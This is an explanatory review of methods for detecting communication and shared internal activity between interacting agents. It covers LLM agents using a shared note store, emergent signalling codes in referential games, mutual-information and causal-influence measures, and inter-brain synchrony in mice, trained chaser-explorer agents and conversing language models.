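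Coordination also depended on an ordinary instruction, "check your workspace again before submitting". In both versions, GPT-6 Astra's agents read another agent's note in 50 of 50 runs with the instruction and 1 of 50 without it. Without it, agents still looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but did not look again after a partner wrote to it. Other models rarely coordinated because they seldom saved their results. When the researchers placed the missing values in the store beforehand, all four models they tested found and used them, including one that had never saved a result in 100 runs of the main experiment.

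It is less clear whether any agent wrote a note for others to read. GPT-6 Astra saved its result in all 50 runs whether the store was shared or private. Abrahamsson and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were keeping notes for themselves, but the instructions were identical, so an agent that hoped for readers would have written just as often in both conditions. The agents' reasoning is more informative. Among 381 agents with linked tasks that read another agent's note, only 21 mentioned another party in their reasoning, and none of those were GPT-6 Astra agents. Most seem to have looked up a name from their instructions without considering who might have saved the value.

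In one case, the apparent coordination was mostly accidental. The second researcher also ran a version with different wording, in which agents chose their own names for notes. In 17 of 50 runs, agents using gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, read a value that another agent had written, although none of them ever listed the contents of the store. The agents often saved their work under generic names such as "calc" and "temp". In 61 of the 76 such reads, an agent returned to a name it had used and found that another agent had overwritten its value.

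The agents were copies of one model, which probably made them more likely to choose the same names. Similar habits and a shared store were enough to pass information between agents that were only trying to read their own notes. No run with this model and wording produced two correct answers to the linked tasks. When Abrahamsson and colleagues counted a read only if the agent had not used that name itself, the number of runs with apparent coordination fell from 17 to 2.

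## Agents that learn a signalling code together

The language models in the guessing game and the shared-store experiment kept their weights fixed while they interacted. When two networks train together, each one's weights change in response to a reward that depends on both. They can develop a shared code that neither had before, and researchers can then compare the two networks' internals.

### The referential game

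Most of this research uses a referential game, a version of the signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. In a form that Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues introduced in 2017, one round goes as follows:

1. A program picks photographs of two different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and marks one as the target.
2. The sender network receives both photographs, with the target always on the left, and picks one symbol from a fixed vocabulary.
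3. The receiver network gets the symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and picks one photograph.
4. If the receiver picks the target, both networks earn a reward of 1.
5. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to make rewarded choices more likely.

The symbols have no meaning at the start. The receiver can identify the target photograph only from the symbol, so a pair that succeeds much more than half the time must be communicating.

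Mutual information between the two agents' outputs can miss a shared code. The symbol and the side the receiver picks have zero mutual information even if the pair never makes a mistake, because the target is on the receiver's left half the time, whatever the symbol. The mutual information is 1 bit when the analyst conditions on the two photographs and their order, because the symbol then determines the side.

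### Agents aligned with each other but not with the images

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt this game with 100 symbols and examined the networks' internal representations. A pre-trained vision network converted each photograph into 4,096 numbers that capture what kind of object it contains. The sender and receiver each mapped these numbers into a representation of their own.

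Bouchacourt and Baroni compared the sender's representation, the receiver's representation and the original input with one another. Like CKA, their score compares patterns of similarity between images, but it uses a rank correlation, so a score of 1 means that two representations rank all the image pairs by similarity in the same order.

They also tested a harder game, in which the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two kinds of object. They trained 100 pairs of agents on each game and counted a pair as successful if it earned at least 80% of the possible reward.

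| Game | Pairs of agents | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 96 successful | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs | 4 unsuccessful | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs | 19 successful | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs | 81 unsuccessful | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The successful agents shared a geometry that differed from the input's. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input, −0.27 in the sender and −0.59 in the receiver. A cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input, 0.94 in the sender and 0.95 in the receiver. Bouchacourt and Baroni had expected the agents to keep the input's similarities, because these already separated the kinds of object the agents had to tell apart.

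They then gave trained agents pairs of random noise vectors instead of photographs. Agents trained on the same photographs succeeded 95% of the time, and those trained on different photographs 87%, compared with 50% by chance. Because the noise contained no objects, these results suggest that the agents' code relied on low-level numerical properties.

When the researchers swapped which noise vector was the target, the sender's most likely symbol changed for more than 99% of pairs. They took this as evidence that the sender compares the two inputs instead of naming the target. But a sender that used only the target and assigned noise vectors evenly to 100 symbols would also change its symbol 99% of the time. The result supports their interpretation only if the sender used far fewer symbols.

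Alignment between the agents does not prove that they have a working code either. In the game with different photographs, the unsuccessful pairs still scored 0.74. Some of them may have communicated a little, since the threshold for success was 80%, but the agents' representations were also correlated before training because they had similar architectures and the same kind of random starting weights. In the easier game, successful pairs scored 0.98 and unsuccessful pairs scored 0.39, which is stronger evidence that learning to communicate increased the alignment, though only four pairs failed.

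### Later versions of the experiment

In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) found the same drift with a newer vision network, DinoV2, and 15 random starts. During training, the agents' representations became more like each other and less like the input. The researchers point out that a high sender-receiver score can mean either that both agents have kept the structure of the images or that both have lost it, so it is also necessary to compare each agent's representations with the input.

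They could prevent the drift by adding a penalty to the training:

penalty = (1 − sender-receiver score) + (1 − sender-input score) + (1 − receiver-input score)

With this penalty, the agents communicated equally well and stayed close to the images. They did not get better at telling apart images that differ in how their parts combine, such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. Because the penalty uses both networks' internal representations to adjust their weights, a high alignment score afterwards is no longer evidence that communication alone aligned the networks.

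Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that the sender-receiver score correlated strongly with topographic similarity, a common measure of whether similar images get similar messages. In these games, then, a measure based on messages provides some evidence about internal alignment. Researchers usually interpret topographic similarity as a sign that a language builds complex meanings from simpler parts, but this correlation is a reason to check the agents' internal representations first.

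The success on noise depends on the game. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) argues that it is not very surprising, because agents that only have to tell two images apart can turn low-level detail, perhaps even individual pixels, into a kind of hash code. In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023), Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues made the receiver choose among 64 images and let the sender transmit a list of 16 or 64 numbers instead of a symbol. When they repeated the noise test, every pair of agents performed at chance.

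The two experiments differed in several ways, so comparing them does not show which differences mattered. Another possible factor is data augmentation, which randomly alters the input images. *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021) found that it was a key factor in producing a partly interpretable code.

Mahaut and colleagues also show that two agents can share a code without their vision networks becoming more alike. They paired agents using seven vision networks with different designs or training, and froze the networks' weights so that only small added layers learned to write and read messages. Pairs with different vision networks picked the right image 95.3% of the time with 16-number messages, compared with 99.3% for pairs with the same network and 1.6% by chance.

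The networks were frozen, so the added layers must have learned to translate between them. A working code therefore shows that a translation exists, but not that the two networks have the same geometry. These networks may still have been fairly similar from the start, since six of the seven had trained on the same collection of images.

### Messages that the listener ignores

Success in a referential game requires communication, but in many other games agents can earn rewards without it. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes two behaviours. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically dependent on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than an empty message would.

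They tested both in simple matrix games. In each round, two agents see a pair of payoff tables, which give each agent's reward for every combination of actions. The agents take turns to send one message each, then choose their actions at the same time. When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents never learned to communicate. Lowe and colleagues then drew new random payoffs for each round and measured speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. The values below are in nats:

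| Training | 2 × 2 payoffs | 4 × 4 payoffs | 8 × 8 payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random messages delivered instead of the real ones | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message layer left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The normal value for the smallest game is 0.202 nats (0.29 bits), slightly more than in the "red" and "blue" table. The value was almost the same when each agent received random messages instead of its partner's, and rewards barely changed (1.43 with real messages and 1.42 with random ones). An observer who took the value as evidence that the agents were announcing their plans to each other could therefore be wrong.

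The dependence came from the architecture. Each agent used one network with two output layers, one for actions and one for messages. To choose actions well, the network had to make situations that called for different actions easy to separate in its last hidden layer. The message layer took the same hidden layer as input, so its output varied with the planned action even when its weights were untrained. When Lowe and colleagues gave messages their own network, most of the dependence disappeared. They found the same pattern with a different training method and agents that remembered the previous five rounds.

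The agents ignored their partner's messages about its plans. Lowe and colleagues trained separate networks, called probes, to predict the partner's action, and leaving out the partner's message did not significantly reduce the probes' accuracy. Both agents could see both payoff tables, which already gave them the information in the messages.

### Measuring whether the listener responds

A researcher might instead calculate instantaneous coordination, the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's action across all rounds. This measure can miss listening. Suppose agent A always announces its action truthfully and agent B always picks the best response. With random payoffs, the best response to "I will take action 1" is action 1 in half the rounds and action 2 in the other half. The mutual information is therefore zero, even though B uses every message.

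Lowe and colleagues treat positive mutual information between agent A's message and agent B's action as sufficient evidence that B is listening, but it isn't sufficient when both agents see the same payoffs. Suppose action 1 is best for both agents in half the rounds and action 2 in the rest. A announces its choice, and B ignores the message and chooses its action from the payoffs. The message and B's action then have 1 bit of mutual information, all of it from the payoffs.

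To avoid both errors, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication:

1. Draw new payoffs and record the probability that A sends each possible message.
2. Give B each possible message in turn, without changing the payoffs, and record B's action probabilities.
3. Compute the mutual information between message and action from these probabilities, for this round alone.
4. Repeat for many rounds and average the results.

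The payoffs cannot act as a common cause here, because they stay fixed within each calculation.

For the agents that had seemed to announce their plans, this measure was close to its minimum. In principle the minimum is zero, but the published values start at the natural logarithm of the number of messages, so only the excess matters. This excess averaged 0.022 nats in the smallest game, 0.005 in the middle one and less than 0.001 in the largest. In the smallest game, the value was within 2% of the minimum in 89% of rounds, so the agents ignored messages most of the time but perhaps not always.

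The result also depends on the weights in the first step. If A always sends the same message for given payoffs, that message gets all the weight and the formula gives zero, even if B would act differently after any other message. A researcher who wants to know whether messages can change B's actions should weight all the messages equally.

Later work adopted the distinction between signalling and listening. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) repeats the warning that positive signalling does not guarantee communication, since the receiver may ignore even very informative messages. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak requirement and adds a stricter version that takes the listener's sensitivity into account. An agent that reacts to one message out of a hundred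 meets the original definition of positive listening. An agent also meets it if an empty message, which it never saw in training, disrupts its behaviour. For this reason, Lowe and colleagues advise against testing for communication simply by switching the channel off.

### Rewarding agents for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar calculation as a reward during training. Suppose A acts first and B can see A's action. After A takes action a, the program works out how B would have behaved if A had acted differently. A's reward is the difference between B's action probabilities given a and B's average probabilities over all the actions A might have taken:

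c(a) = Σ_b p(b|a,z) log ( p(b|a,z) / p(b|z) ), where p(b|z) = Σ_a′ p(b|a′,z) p(a′|z)

Here z is everything else that determines B's action, namely B's own observation and the internal state of its memory.

The average of this reward is a conditional mutual information. Weighting c(a) by how often A takes each action gives

Σ_a p(a|z) c(a) = Σ_a Σ_b p(a|z) p(b|a,z) log ( p(b|a,z) / p(b|z) ).

The product p(a|z) p(b|a,z) is the joint probability p(a,b|z). Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p(a|z) turns it into p(a,b|z) / (p(a|z) p(b|z)). The average is therefore

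Σ_a Σ_b p(a,b|z) log ( p(a,b|z) / (p(a|z) p(b|z)) ) = I(A;B|Z=z),

and averaging over z gives I(A;B|Z).

In the example of the "red" and "blue" agents, conditioning on z distinguishes copying from following a common cue. If B copies A's word with probability 0.8, the influence of either word is 0.278 bits, the same as the mutual information in their table. If both agents follow a common cue instead, the influence is zero, because the cue is part of z and changing A's word leaves B's probabilities unchanged.

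The mutual information calculation needs to condition on whatever else reaches the listener, but not on what only the sender can see. Suppose A sees an apple half the time and moves only when it does, and B cannot see the apple but follows whenever A moves. Conditioned on B's view, the mutual information between their actions is 1 bit. If the analyst also conditions on A's view, it falls to zero because the apple determines both actions, even though B is relying entirely on A. The analyst can settle whether B relies on A by making A move when there is no apple and seeing whether B follows.

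In Cleanup, a game in which five agents clean a river so that apples will grow, one agent trained with the influence reward moved only when it was going for an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view. The five agents' total score averaged 190 with this reward, compared with 89 for standard agents. In Harvest, a game in which apples stop growing back if the agents take too many, the average was 1,073 with the reward and 485 for standard agents.

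In a second experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave the agents a separate message channel and rewarded messages that influenced others. They then measured instantaneous coordination between messages and other agents' actions, without conditioning on what any agent observed. Coordination was high only when influence was at or above its average, which it exceeded at fewer than 10% of time steps. The two measures are partly related by definition, because influence is large when the listener's action depends strongly on the message. The agents also produced actions and messages from the same network, a design that led to misleading speaker consistency scores in Lowe and colleagues' work. Agents with the same design but no influence reward had lower speaker consistency, so the architecture alone cannot explain the difference.

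The influence reward requires access to the other agent's policy. In a third experiment, Jaques and colleagues removed this requirement by training each agent to predict the others' next actions and to estimate its own influence from those predictions. Because the estimates depend on accurate predictions, an agent received the reward only when it could see the agent it was trying to influence. The total score in Cleanup rose to 392. These agents are trained to predict each other, but that doesn't require their networks to represent the game in the same way.

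### Recent measures that do not condition on observations

In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) reward agents for influencing a partner and for being influenced. Two agents move around a circle, and each feels the same signal when it crosses its partner, a fixed object or the partner's "shadow". The shadow is a point that moves with the partner, but the partner feels nothing when the other agent crosses it. Each agent records its last 20 short exchanges. It estimates the mutual information between signals it felt while standing still and signals it then caused by moving, and between signals it caused and signals it felt afterwards. Its reward is the recent increase in these two quantities.

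Neither quantity conditions on the agents' positions or on what both can feel. The design does rule out one false explanation, since a fixed object cannot produce a signal while the agent stands still. But agents could earn some reward from the partner's shadow, so a positive value does not require influence in both directions. Twenty exchanges are also very few for estimating mutual information. Fernando and colleagues added pseudo-counts to the table so that a few events would not change the reward much.

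Agents with these rewards spent more time crossing each other than crossing objects or shadows. Rewarding influence alone worked just as well, because the agents took turns.

Another experiment gives better evidence of influence than the mutual information does. In each episode, one agent saw a random signal indicating which half of the circle its partner should be in. That agent gained a point for every step the partner spent there and lost one for every step elsewhere, while the partner gained nothing. With both mutual information rewards added, the partner learned to go to the correct half. Only the first agent saw the signal, so the partner's position could depend on the signal only through the first agent's behaviour. Without the added rewards the partner did not cooperate, and with the influence reward alone the agents did worse.

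Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, measure what they call action coupling in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup together. A language model wrote reward programs, the agents trained on them, and the results guided a second generation of programs. The measure is normalised mutual information:

NMI = I(A;B) / √( H(A) × H(B) )

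Urgun and Gungor use a measure that runs from 0 to 1. They compute it from the two agents' actions across all time steps, without conditioning on the state of the kitchen. Both the measure and performance rose over the generations in all four kitchen layouts. In the layout with the largest gain, deliveries per episode went from 0.15 to 7.65. They conclude that the agents learned to base their actions more strongly on their partner's.

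The measure cannot show whether the agents influence each other. Both agents see the state of the kitchen and act at the same moment, so neither can respond to the other's current action. If each samples its action independently, any coupling between their actions must come from the state, however well they cooperate. Two agents that both wait while the soup cooks and both act when it is ready could score 1 without taking any notice of each other. The state includes the results of each agent's earlier moves, so the agents may well influence each other through it. To test this, a researcher would have to change one agent's move and see how the other acts next.

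The normalised score can also rise without any increase in mutual information. If two agents share 0.1 bits and each has an action entropy of 2.5 bits, the score is 0.04. If training makes their actions more predictable and each entropy falls to 1 bit, the same 0.1 bits gives a score of 0.10. Urgun and Gungor also average the score only over reward programs whose agents reached a minimum level of success, so part of the trend could reflect which programs were included.

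## Shared activity patterns in interacting mice and trained agents

Bouchacourt and Baroni compared two agents' representations image by image after training. In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) tracked activity inside both partners as they interacted. They applied the same method to pairs of mice and pairs of artificial agents, and in the agents they could also remove the activity that the partners shared. They measured how the partners' activity varied together over time, not how similar the geometry of their concepts was.

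### Partial least squares correlation

Suppose a researcher records n₁ neurons in one mouse and n₂ in another at T moments. Correlating the two averages gives a single number and can hide a link that involves only some of the neurons. Partial least squares correlation searches for the weighted combinations of neurons that vary together most strongly across the two brains:

1. Rescale each neuron's activity to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This gives a table X with T rows and n₁ columns for mouse 1, and a table Y with T rows and n₂ columns for mouse 2.
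2. Compute the cross-covariance matrix C = XᵀY / T. Each cell is the cross-correlation at lag zero between one neuron in mouse 1 and one in mouse 2.
3. Split C by singular value decomposition into C = W_X Δ W_Yᵀ. Each column of W_X is a set of weights for mouse 1's neurons, and the matching column of W_Y is a set for mouse 2's. The matching entry in Δ is the covariance between the two weighted sums. The pairs of columns run from the largest covariance to the smallest.
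4. Shift one mouse's record in time against the other's by a random amount and recompute, 10,000 times. Keep a dimension if both its covariance and its correlation exceed the 97.5th percentile of the shifted values. Stop at the first failure, so that a pair of mice whose dimensions 1, 2, 3 and 5 pass has three shared dimensions.
5. Call the dimensions that pass the shared subspace. Everything at right angles to them is the unique subspace.

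Suppose there are two neurons in each mouse, x₁ and x₂ in mouse 1 and y₁ and y₂ in mouse 2. If y₁ has a correlation of 0.3 with x₁ and 0.4 with x₂, and all other correlations are zero, then C has one non-zero singular value, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The weights are 0.6 and 0.8 in mouse 1, and 1 and 0 in mouse 2. The combination 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ therefore has a correlation of 0.5 with y₁, higher than x₁ or x₂ has alone. The unique subspace contains 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂ in mouse 1 and y₂ in mouse 2.

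In this example, half of each mouse's variance lies in the shared subspace, because the subspace covers one of two dimensions with equal variance. But with a correlation of 0.5, a linear prediction from the partner's activity would explain 25% of the variance in that dimension, or one eighth of the mouse's total. When Zhang and colleagues report a percentage of shared variance, they mean the variance in the shared dimensions, not the variance that the partner's activity predicts.

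With about 120 neurons in each mouse, C has over 14,000 cells, and step 4 corrects for the size of that search.

### Recordings from pairs of mice

Zhang and colleagues put two unfamiliar mice in a cage, first for 10 minutes on either side of an opaque divider and then 20 minutes together. Miniature microscopes on the animals' heads filmed neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps regulate social behaviour. The neurons carried a sensor that glows when they are active. In some pairs the sensor was in glutamatergic neurons, which excite other neurons and make up most of the cortex's neurons. In others it was in GABAergic neurons, which inhibit other neurons.

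| | Glutamatergic neurons | GABAergic neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of mice | 13 | 14 |
| Neurons recorded | 9,006 | 3,331 |
| Average per mouse | 346 | 119 |
| Share that responded during social behaviour | 10% | 45% |
| Variance in the shared subspace | about 5% | about 30% |

The difference between the cell types remained when the researchers reduced the glutamatergic sample to the size of the GABAergic one. However, the pairs are not fully independent. The same 14 males formed all 14 GABAergic pairs, so each animal was in two pairs on average, and the total of 3,331 neurons probably counts many of them twice.

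Several controls address false positives from slow signals. The cross-correlation between the two brains' average activity peaked at zero lag, and phase-randomised versions of the same traces showed only chance correlation. The correlation between brains also remained after pre-whitening, which removes each neuron's autocorrelation.

The researchers also compared mice from different pairs. The correlation was not significantly above chance, so a routine that every session followed cannot explain the result. With the divider in place, the correlation was lower and neither cell type had any significant shared dimensions. The divided session was half as long, which makes shared dimensions harder to detect. But in the session the mice spent together, the researchers also found more shared dimensions during social moments than during non-social ones.

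None of this rules out a common cause within a pair. For example, a fight happens to both mice at once, and a divider prevents fights along with all other contact.

Zhang and colleagues therefore asked whether the shared dimensions merely reflect coordinated movement. They tracked 75 features of posture and motion in both animals and looked for combinations of features that correlated between the two mice. These combinations accounted for only 9% of the variance in behaviour, and 20% during attack and defence. The behaviour of both mice together explained about 28% of the variance in the GABAergic shared subspace, compared with 13% of the variance in all GABAergic activity.

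Part of that 28% came from partner behaviour that had no counterpart in the mouse's own movement. This uncoordinated behaviour accounted for 20% of the variance that behaviour could explain, or about 6% of all variance in the shared subspace. Its contribution in the unique subspace was close to chance. The 6% is small, and the method makes it a lower bound, but it is good evidence that these neurons respond to what the other animal does. The tracked behaviour leaves most of the variance in the shared subspace unexplained. The remainder could reflect smells, sounds, attention or arousal, which the researchers did not measure.

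### The dispute over synchrony between brains

Hyperscanning is the simultaneous recording of several brains, and neuroscientists have long disagreed about what a correlation between brains means. *On the interpretation of synchronization in EEG hyperscanning studies* (Burgess, 2013) starts from Christiaan Huygens's 1665 description of pendulum clocks that fell into a fixed rhythm when they hung from the same support. Two clocks can keep a constant relationship because each influences the other, one drives the other, an outside force moves both, or they happen to run at the same rate.

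Burgess demonstrated the problem with electrical recordings from people's scalps. He took recordings made separately, under the same experimental conditions, and analysed them as if the people had interacted. Using popular measures, he found connections between the brains, because each condition changed everyone's brain rhythms in a similar way. Burgess points out that a stricter statistical threshold would not remove these connections, since the recordings really were similar.

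Part of the fault lay in measures that ask only whether the difference between two rhythms stays constant. For ordinary variables, the variance of a difference is

σ²(x − y) = σ²(x) + σ²(y) − 2ρ σ(x) σ(y),

where ρ is their correlation. The result is small when x and y vary together, but also when each hardly varies at all. Two steady rhythms of 10 cycles per second will therefore look synchronised in separate rooms. Burgess recommended circular correlation, which measures whether departures from the expected rhythm in one brain accompany departures in the other. Zimmermann, Schultz-Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Arbitrary methodological decisions skew inter-brain synchronization estimates in hyperscanning-EEG studies*, later found the standard way of computing it less reliable than a revised version.

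The mouse study does well by this standard. It compared mice from different pairs, a comparison close to Burgess's test, and found no significant correlation between them. A common experience could still explain the correlation within pairs. The Amsterdam psychology magazine Spiegeloog describes an example from Clay Holroyd's 2022 critique, in which people who watch the same film show similar brain activity without interacting.

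Defenders of hyperscanning reply that interaction adds something beyond shared experience. Hakim (2023) lists three competing explanations: direct coupling, responses to a shared environment (Holroyd's view) and mutual prediction, which Antonia Hamilton defended in 2021. *Dispositional empathy as a driver of inter-individual neural phase synchrony* (2025) traces mutual prediction theory to Kingsbury and colleagues. Lyle Kingsbury also co-authored the mouse study. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* explains that, under this theory, each person uses overlapping brain systems to act and to predict the partner's actions, so activity in the two brains will match as long as the predictions are accurate.

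This can produce a correlation even if the partners' behaviour is unrelated. Let s₁ and s₂ be the behaviour of mouse 1 and mouse 2, independent and with equal variance. Suppose mouse 1's activity is s₁ + b s₂ and mouse 2's is s₂ + b s₁, where b is the strength with which each brain registers the partner. The correlation between the brains is then

2b / (1 + b²).

The correlation is zero if b is zero and 0.8 if b is 0.5. The formula requires each brain to register what the partner is doing, but not to predict what it will do next. The findings on partner behaviour in mice fit this account. They don't establish prediction in the strict sense, because a mouse can see, hear or feel much of what its partner is currently doing.

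Another reply comes from a model of coupled brains. Zhang, Rose and Yartsev (2022), in *A unifying mechanism governing inter-brain neural relationship during social interactions*, recorded bats and found that the activity two brains had in common changed slowly while the difference between them fluctuated fast. In the simplest version of their model, each brain's activity decays at a rate C_S and receives an input of strength C_I from the other brain, plus independent noise. The average of the two brains then decays at the rate C_S − C_I and the difference at the rate C_S + C_I. The ratio of their variances is

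(C_S + C_I) / (C_S − C_I).

If C_I is half of C_S, the average has three times the variance of the difference and changes three times as slowly. One kind of coupling therefore explains both observations without any common input.

The simple version exists partly because a reviewer for the journal eLife objected that the full model was too complex to evaluate. In their published response, the three researchers also accept that the model lets behaviour affect neural activity but not the reverse. Common input could also explain the pattern, because even if C_I is zero, two bats that receive the same slow input and have their own fast noise will show a large, slow average and a fast difference. The researchers tried to remove the effects of the behaviours they had scored, but this would not remove the effect of an unscored input.

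Part of the disagreement is over what counts as synchronization. Hamilton (2026) uses "true synchronization" only for rhythms that each partner sustains alone and that lock together through interaction, and "entrainment" for rhythms driven by an outside signal, such as a musical beat. By this definition, Zhang, Phi and colleagues found correlated activity in mice, not synchronization, because they did not show that the neurons keep a rhythm of their own.

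*Towards an informational account of interpersonal coordination* (Chidichimo, Luppi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field needs more tools and a common framework, and that information theory could supply both. Information measures would also detect nonlinear relationships, which partial least squares correlation misses, and they can describe groups of three or more. However, these measures do not settle the dispute over common input, because conditioning on that input requires a full record of what both brains received, and nobody has such a record for two mice in a cage.

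### The chaser and the explorer

Researchers have a full record of an artificial agent's inputs. Zhang, Phi and colleagues trained two agents, an explorer and a chaser, on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. The explorer's goal was to visit new tiles, and the chaser's was to block the explorer by colliding with it. At every step, each agent received its own position. It also received its partner's position if the partner was inside its 7-by-7-tile field of view; otherwise that part of the input was blank.

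Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 units, which carried its hidden state from one step to the next, and the two agents shared no weights. Each network had two outputs, one to choose among four moves and one to estimate future reward. Training took 20,000 rounds of 4,000 steps, and the researchers trained ten pairs from different random starts. They then recorded 25 episodes of 500 steps for each pair, leaving out episodes in which the agents got stuck.

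For comparison, they trained ten more pairs in a "non-social" version, where agents got no reward for collisions and could not see their partners. Those agents learned to explore, but they collided no more often than untrained ones. In the social version, collisions became more frequent during training and the chaser kept the explorer in view for longer. The chaser's hidden states also came to contain information about the explorer. A simple classifier could detect from a social agent's activity whether a collision was happening and whether its partner was approaching or escaping, but it could not do so for the non-social agents.

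The social pairs had significantly more shared dimensions than the non-social pairs, and their top dimension had a higher correlation. Shifting one agent's activity in time reduced the covariance in this dimension for social pairs but not for non-social ones. In mice, the same shift reduced covariance when the animals were together but not when the divider separated them. The researchers also found shared dimensions in a cooperative grid game, a coin-collecting game based on the prisoner's dilemma, and a visually richer chase with agents from earlier work. *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has since looked for an analogue in language models.

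Zhang, Phi and colleagues also tested whether common input could explain the result. They gave non-social agents the same view of the partner that social agents had, or a view of the whole grid, and found almost no shared dimensions. They conclude that the shared activity comes mainly from social interaction rather than common input.

The test supports the narrower conclusion that common input produces correlated activity only if the networks also learn to encode that input. A non-social agent gets no reward for using its partner's position, so its network need not encode it. In networks that have learned to encode the common input, that input may still be the source of the correlated activity.

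Each agent's recurrent network computes its hidden state from its current input and its previous hidden state, with no randomness. The two networks' hidden states therefore share no further information once the analyst knows the full history of what each agent received. The same is true of language models once their contexts are known.

The two histories also overlap heavily. If each field of view is centred on its agent, as the odd width suggests, the chaser and the explorer always see each other at the same moments. At those moments, both networks receive the same two positions, with "self" and "partner" swapped. At all other times, both receive a blank in place of the partner. If a researcher saved the positions from one chase and fed them to the two networks on separate computers a week apart, the hidden states and the shared dimensions would be the same as before.

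### One representation or two records

The correlation between the agents' activity therefore comes from both networks recording the same chase. The interaction still matters because each agent's moves depend on where the other one is, so it shapes both agents' positions. But the correlation reflects no link between the networks beyond those positions.

Two mice can have correlated neural activity even if they encode the same events very differently. Partial least squares correlation fits separate weights to each partner, so a shared dimension might represent "I am attacking" in one mouse and "I am under attack" in the other. The two signals would rise and fall together because every attack involves both mice. To test whether the mice encode attacks in the same way, a researcher would have to compare mouse 1's activity when it attacks with mouse 2's activity when it attacks, at different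 moments, instead of correlating simultaneous signals.

A correlation also does not show what the activity means to each partner. *Integrating neural, physiological, and interoceptive measures in social interaction* (2026) notes that two people's brain activity may align while their emotions differ.

Encoding both self and other is still more than a passive response to the same scene. In the agents, the chaser represented its partner's behaviour more strongly than the explorer did, and chasers with a stronger representation achieved more collisions. Mice that chased more also represented their partners more strongly. One would expect these differences between roles if each network tracks the other as its own role requires. They fit mutual prediction, or at least mutual monitoring, better than they fit a common code.

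### Removing the shared dimensions

The correlations do not show whether the agents use the activity in the shared dimensions. To test this, Zhang, Phi and colleagues removed the ten strongest shared dimensions from the chaser. If P is a matrix whose columns are those ten directions, the altered hidden state is

h′ = (I − PPᵀ) h,

where I is the identity matrix. This sets the activity along the ten directions to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The chaser then chose its moves from h′ in 100 new episodes of 100 steps.

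The altered agent collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away. All three differences from the original pairs were significant. The article calls the reduction in social actions substantial but shows its size only in plots. As a control, the researchers removed 25 other directions that accounted for about as much variance, and social behaviour did not fall significantly.

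The experiment shows that the chaser uses something in those ten dimensions, which recordings alone could not establish, but the control is rather weak. The researchers obtained the 25 directions by shifting each unit's activity by a different amount. This destroys the relationships between units, so there is little reason to expect these directions to carry information about the task. The choice among four moves depends on only four weighted sums of the 256 units. Removing 25 random directions would remove about 10% of the squared length of those weights (25/256), whereas the ten shared dimensions may overlap with the weights far more. A harder test would remove the strongest dimensions of the chaser's unique subspace, which contain real activity that does not correlate with the partner's.

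UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* describes the result as direct evidence that "synchronized neural patterns causally drive social interactions". The experiment did not vary synchrony separately from the information the synchronized activity carries. The removed dimensions correlate with the explorer's network because they contain information about the chase, probably including where the explorer is. A chaser that loses this information will chase badly regardless of the activity in its partner's network.

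Novembre and Iannetti (2021), in *Hyperscanning Alone Cannot Prove Causality. Multibrain Stimulation Can*, argue that researchers need to stimulate several brains at once to test whether synchrony itself helps people interact. Another approach is to train people to raise their synchrony. In *Shaping inter-brain plasticity*, pairs of strangers received either live feedback on how closely their activity in one frontal region matched or sham feedback. Synchrony rose significantly only in the third of three sessions. Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because people might achieve it by paying more attention to each other.

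Zhang, Phi and colleagues' data include a more direct test of whether chasing requires synchrony. To compare agents on equal terms, they also ran each trained chaser against a partner that moved at random and had no hidden state that could match the chaser's. Chasers from the social version still collided with this partner more often, kept it in view for longer and stayed closer to it than non-social chasers did.

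## Predicting one language model's internal state from its partner's

Both brains in a pair of mice are active all the time, so a researcher can correlate simultaneous signals. Language models in conversation take turns, and each computes new hidden states only when it processes its prompt or writes. *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models* therefore tests whether one model's hidden state predicts its partner's hidden state at the partner's next turn. The paper calls this predictability neural synchrony, by analogy with synchrony between brains, and notes that the term is a metaphor. As in the mouse study, synchrony here means activity that varies together over time.

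### Role-play between six models

The researchers used six small open models from 2023 and 2024: three versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. These form 15 pairs of different models, plus six pairs in which a model talks to a copy of itself. Of the 21 pairs, six are within the Mistral family, six are within the Llama family and nine are mixed.

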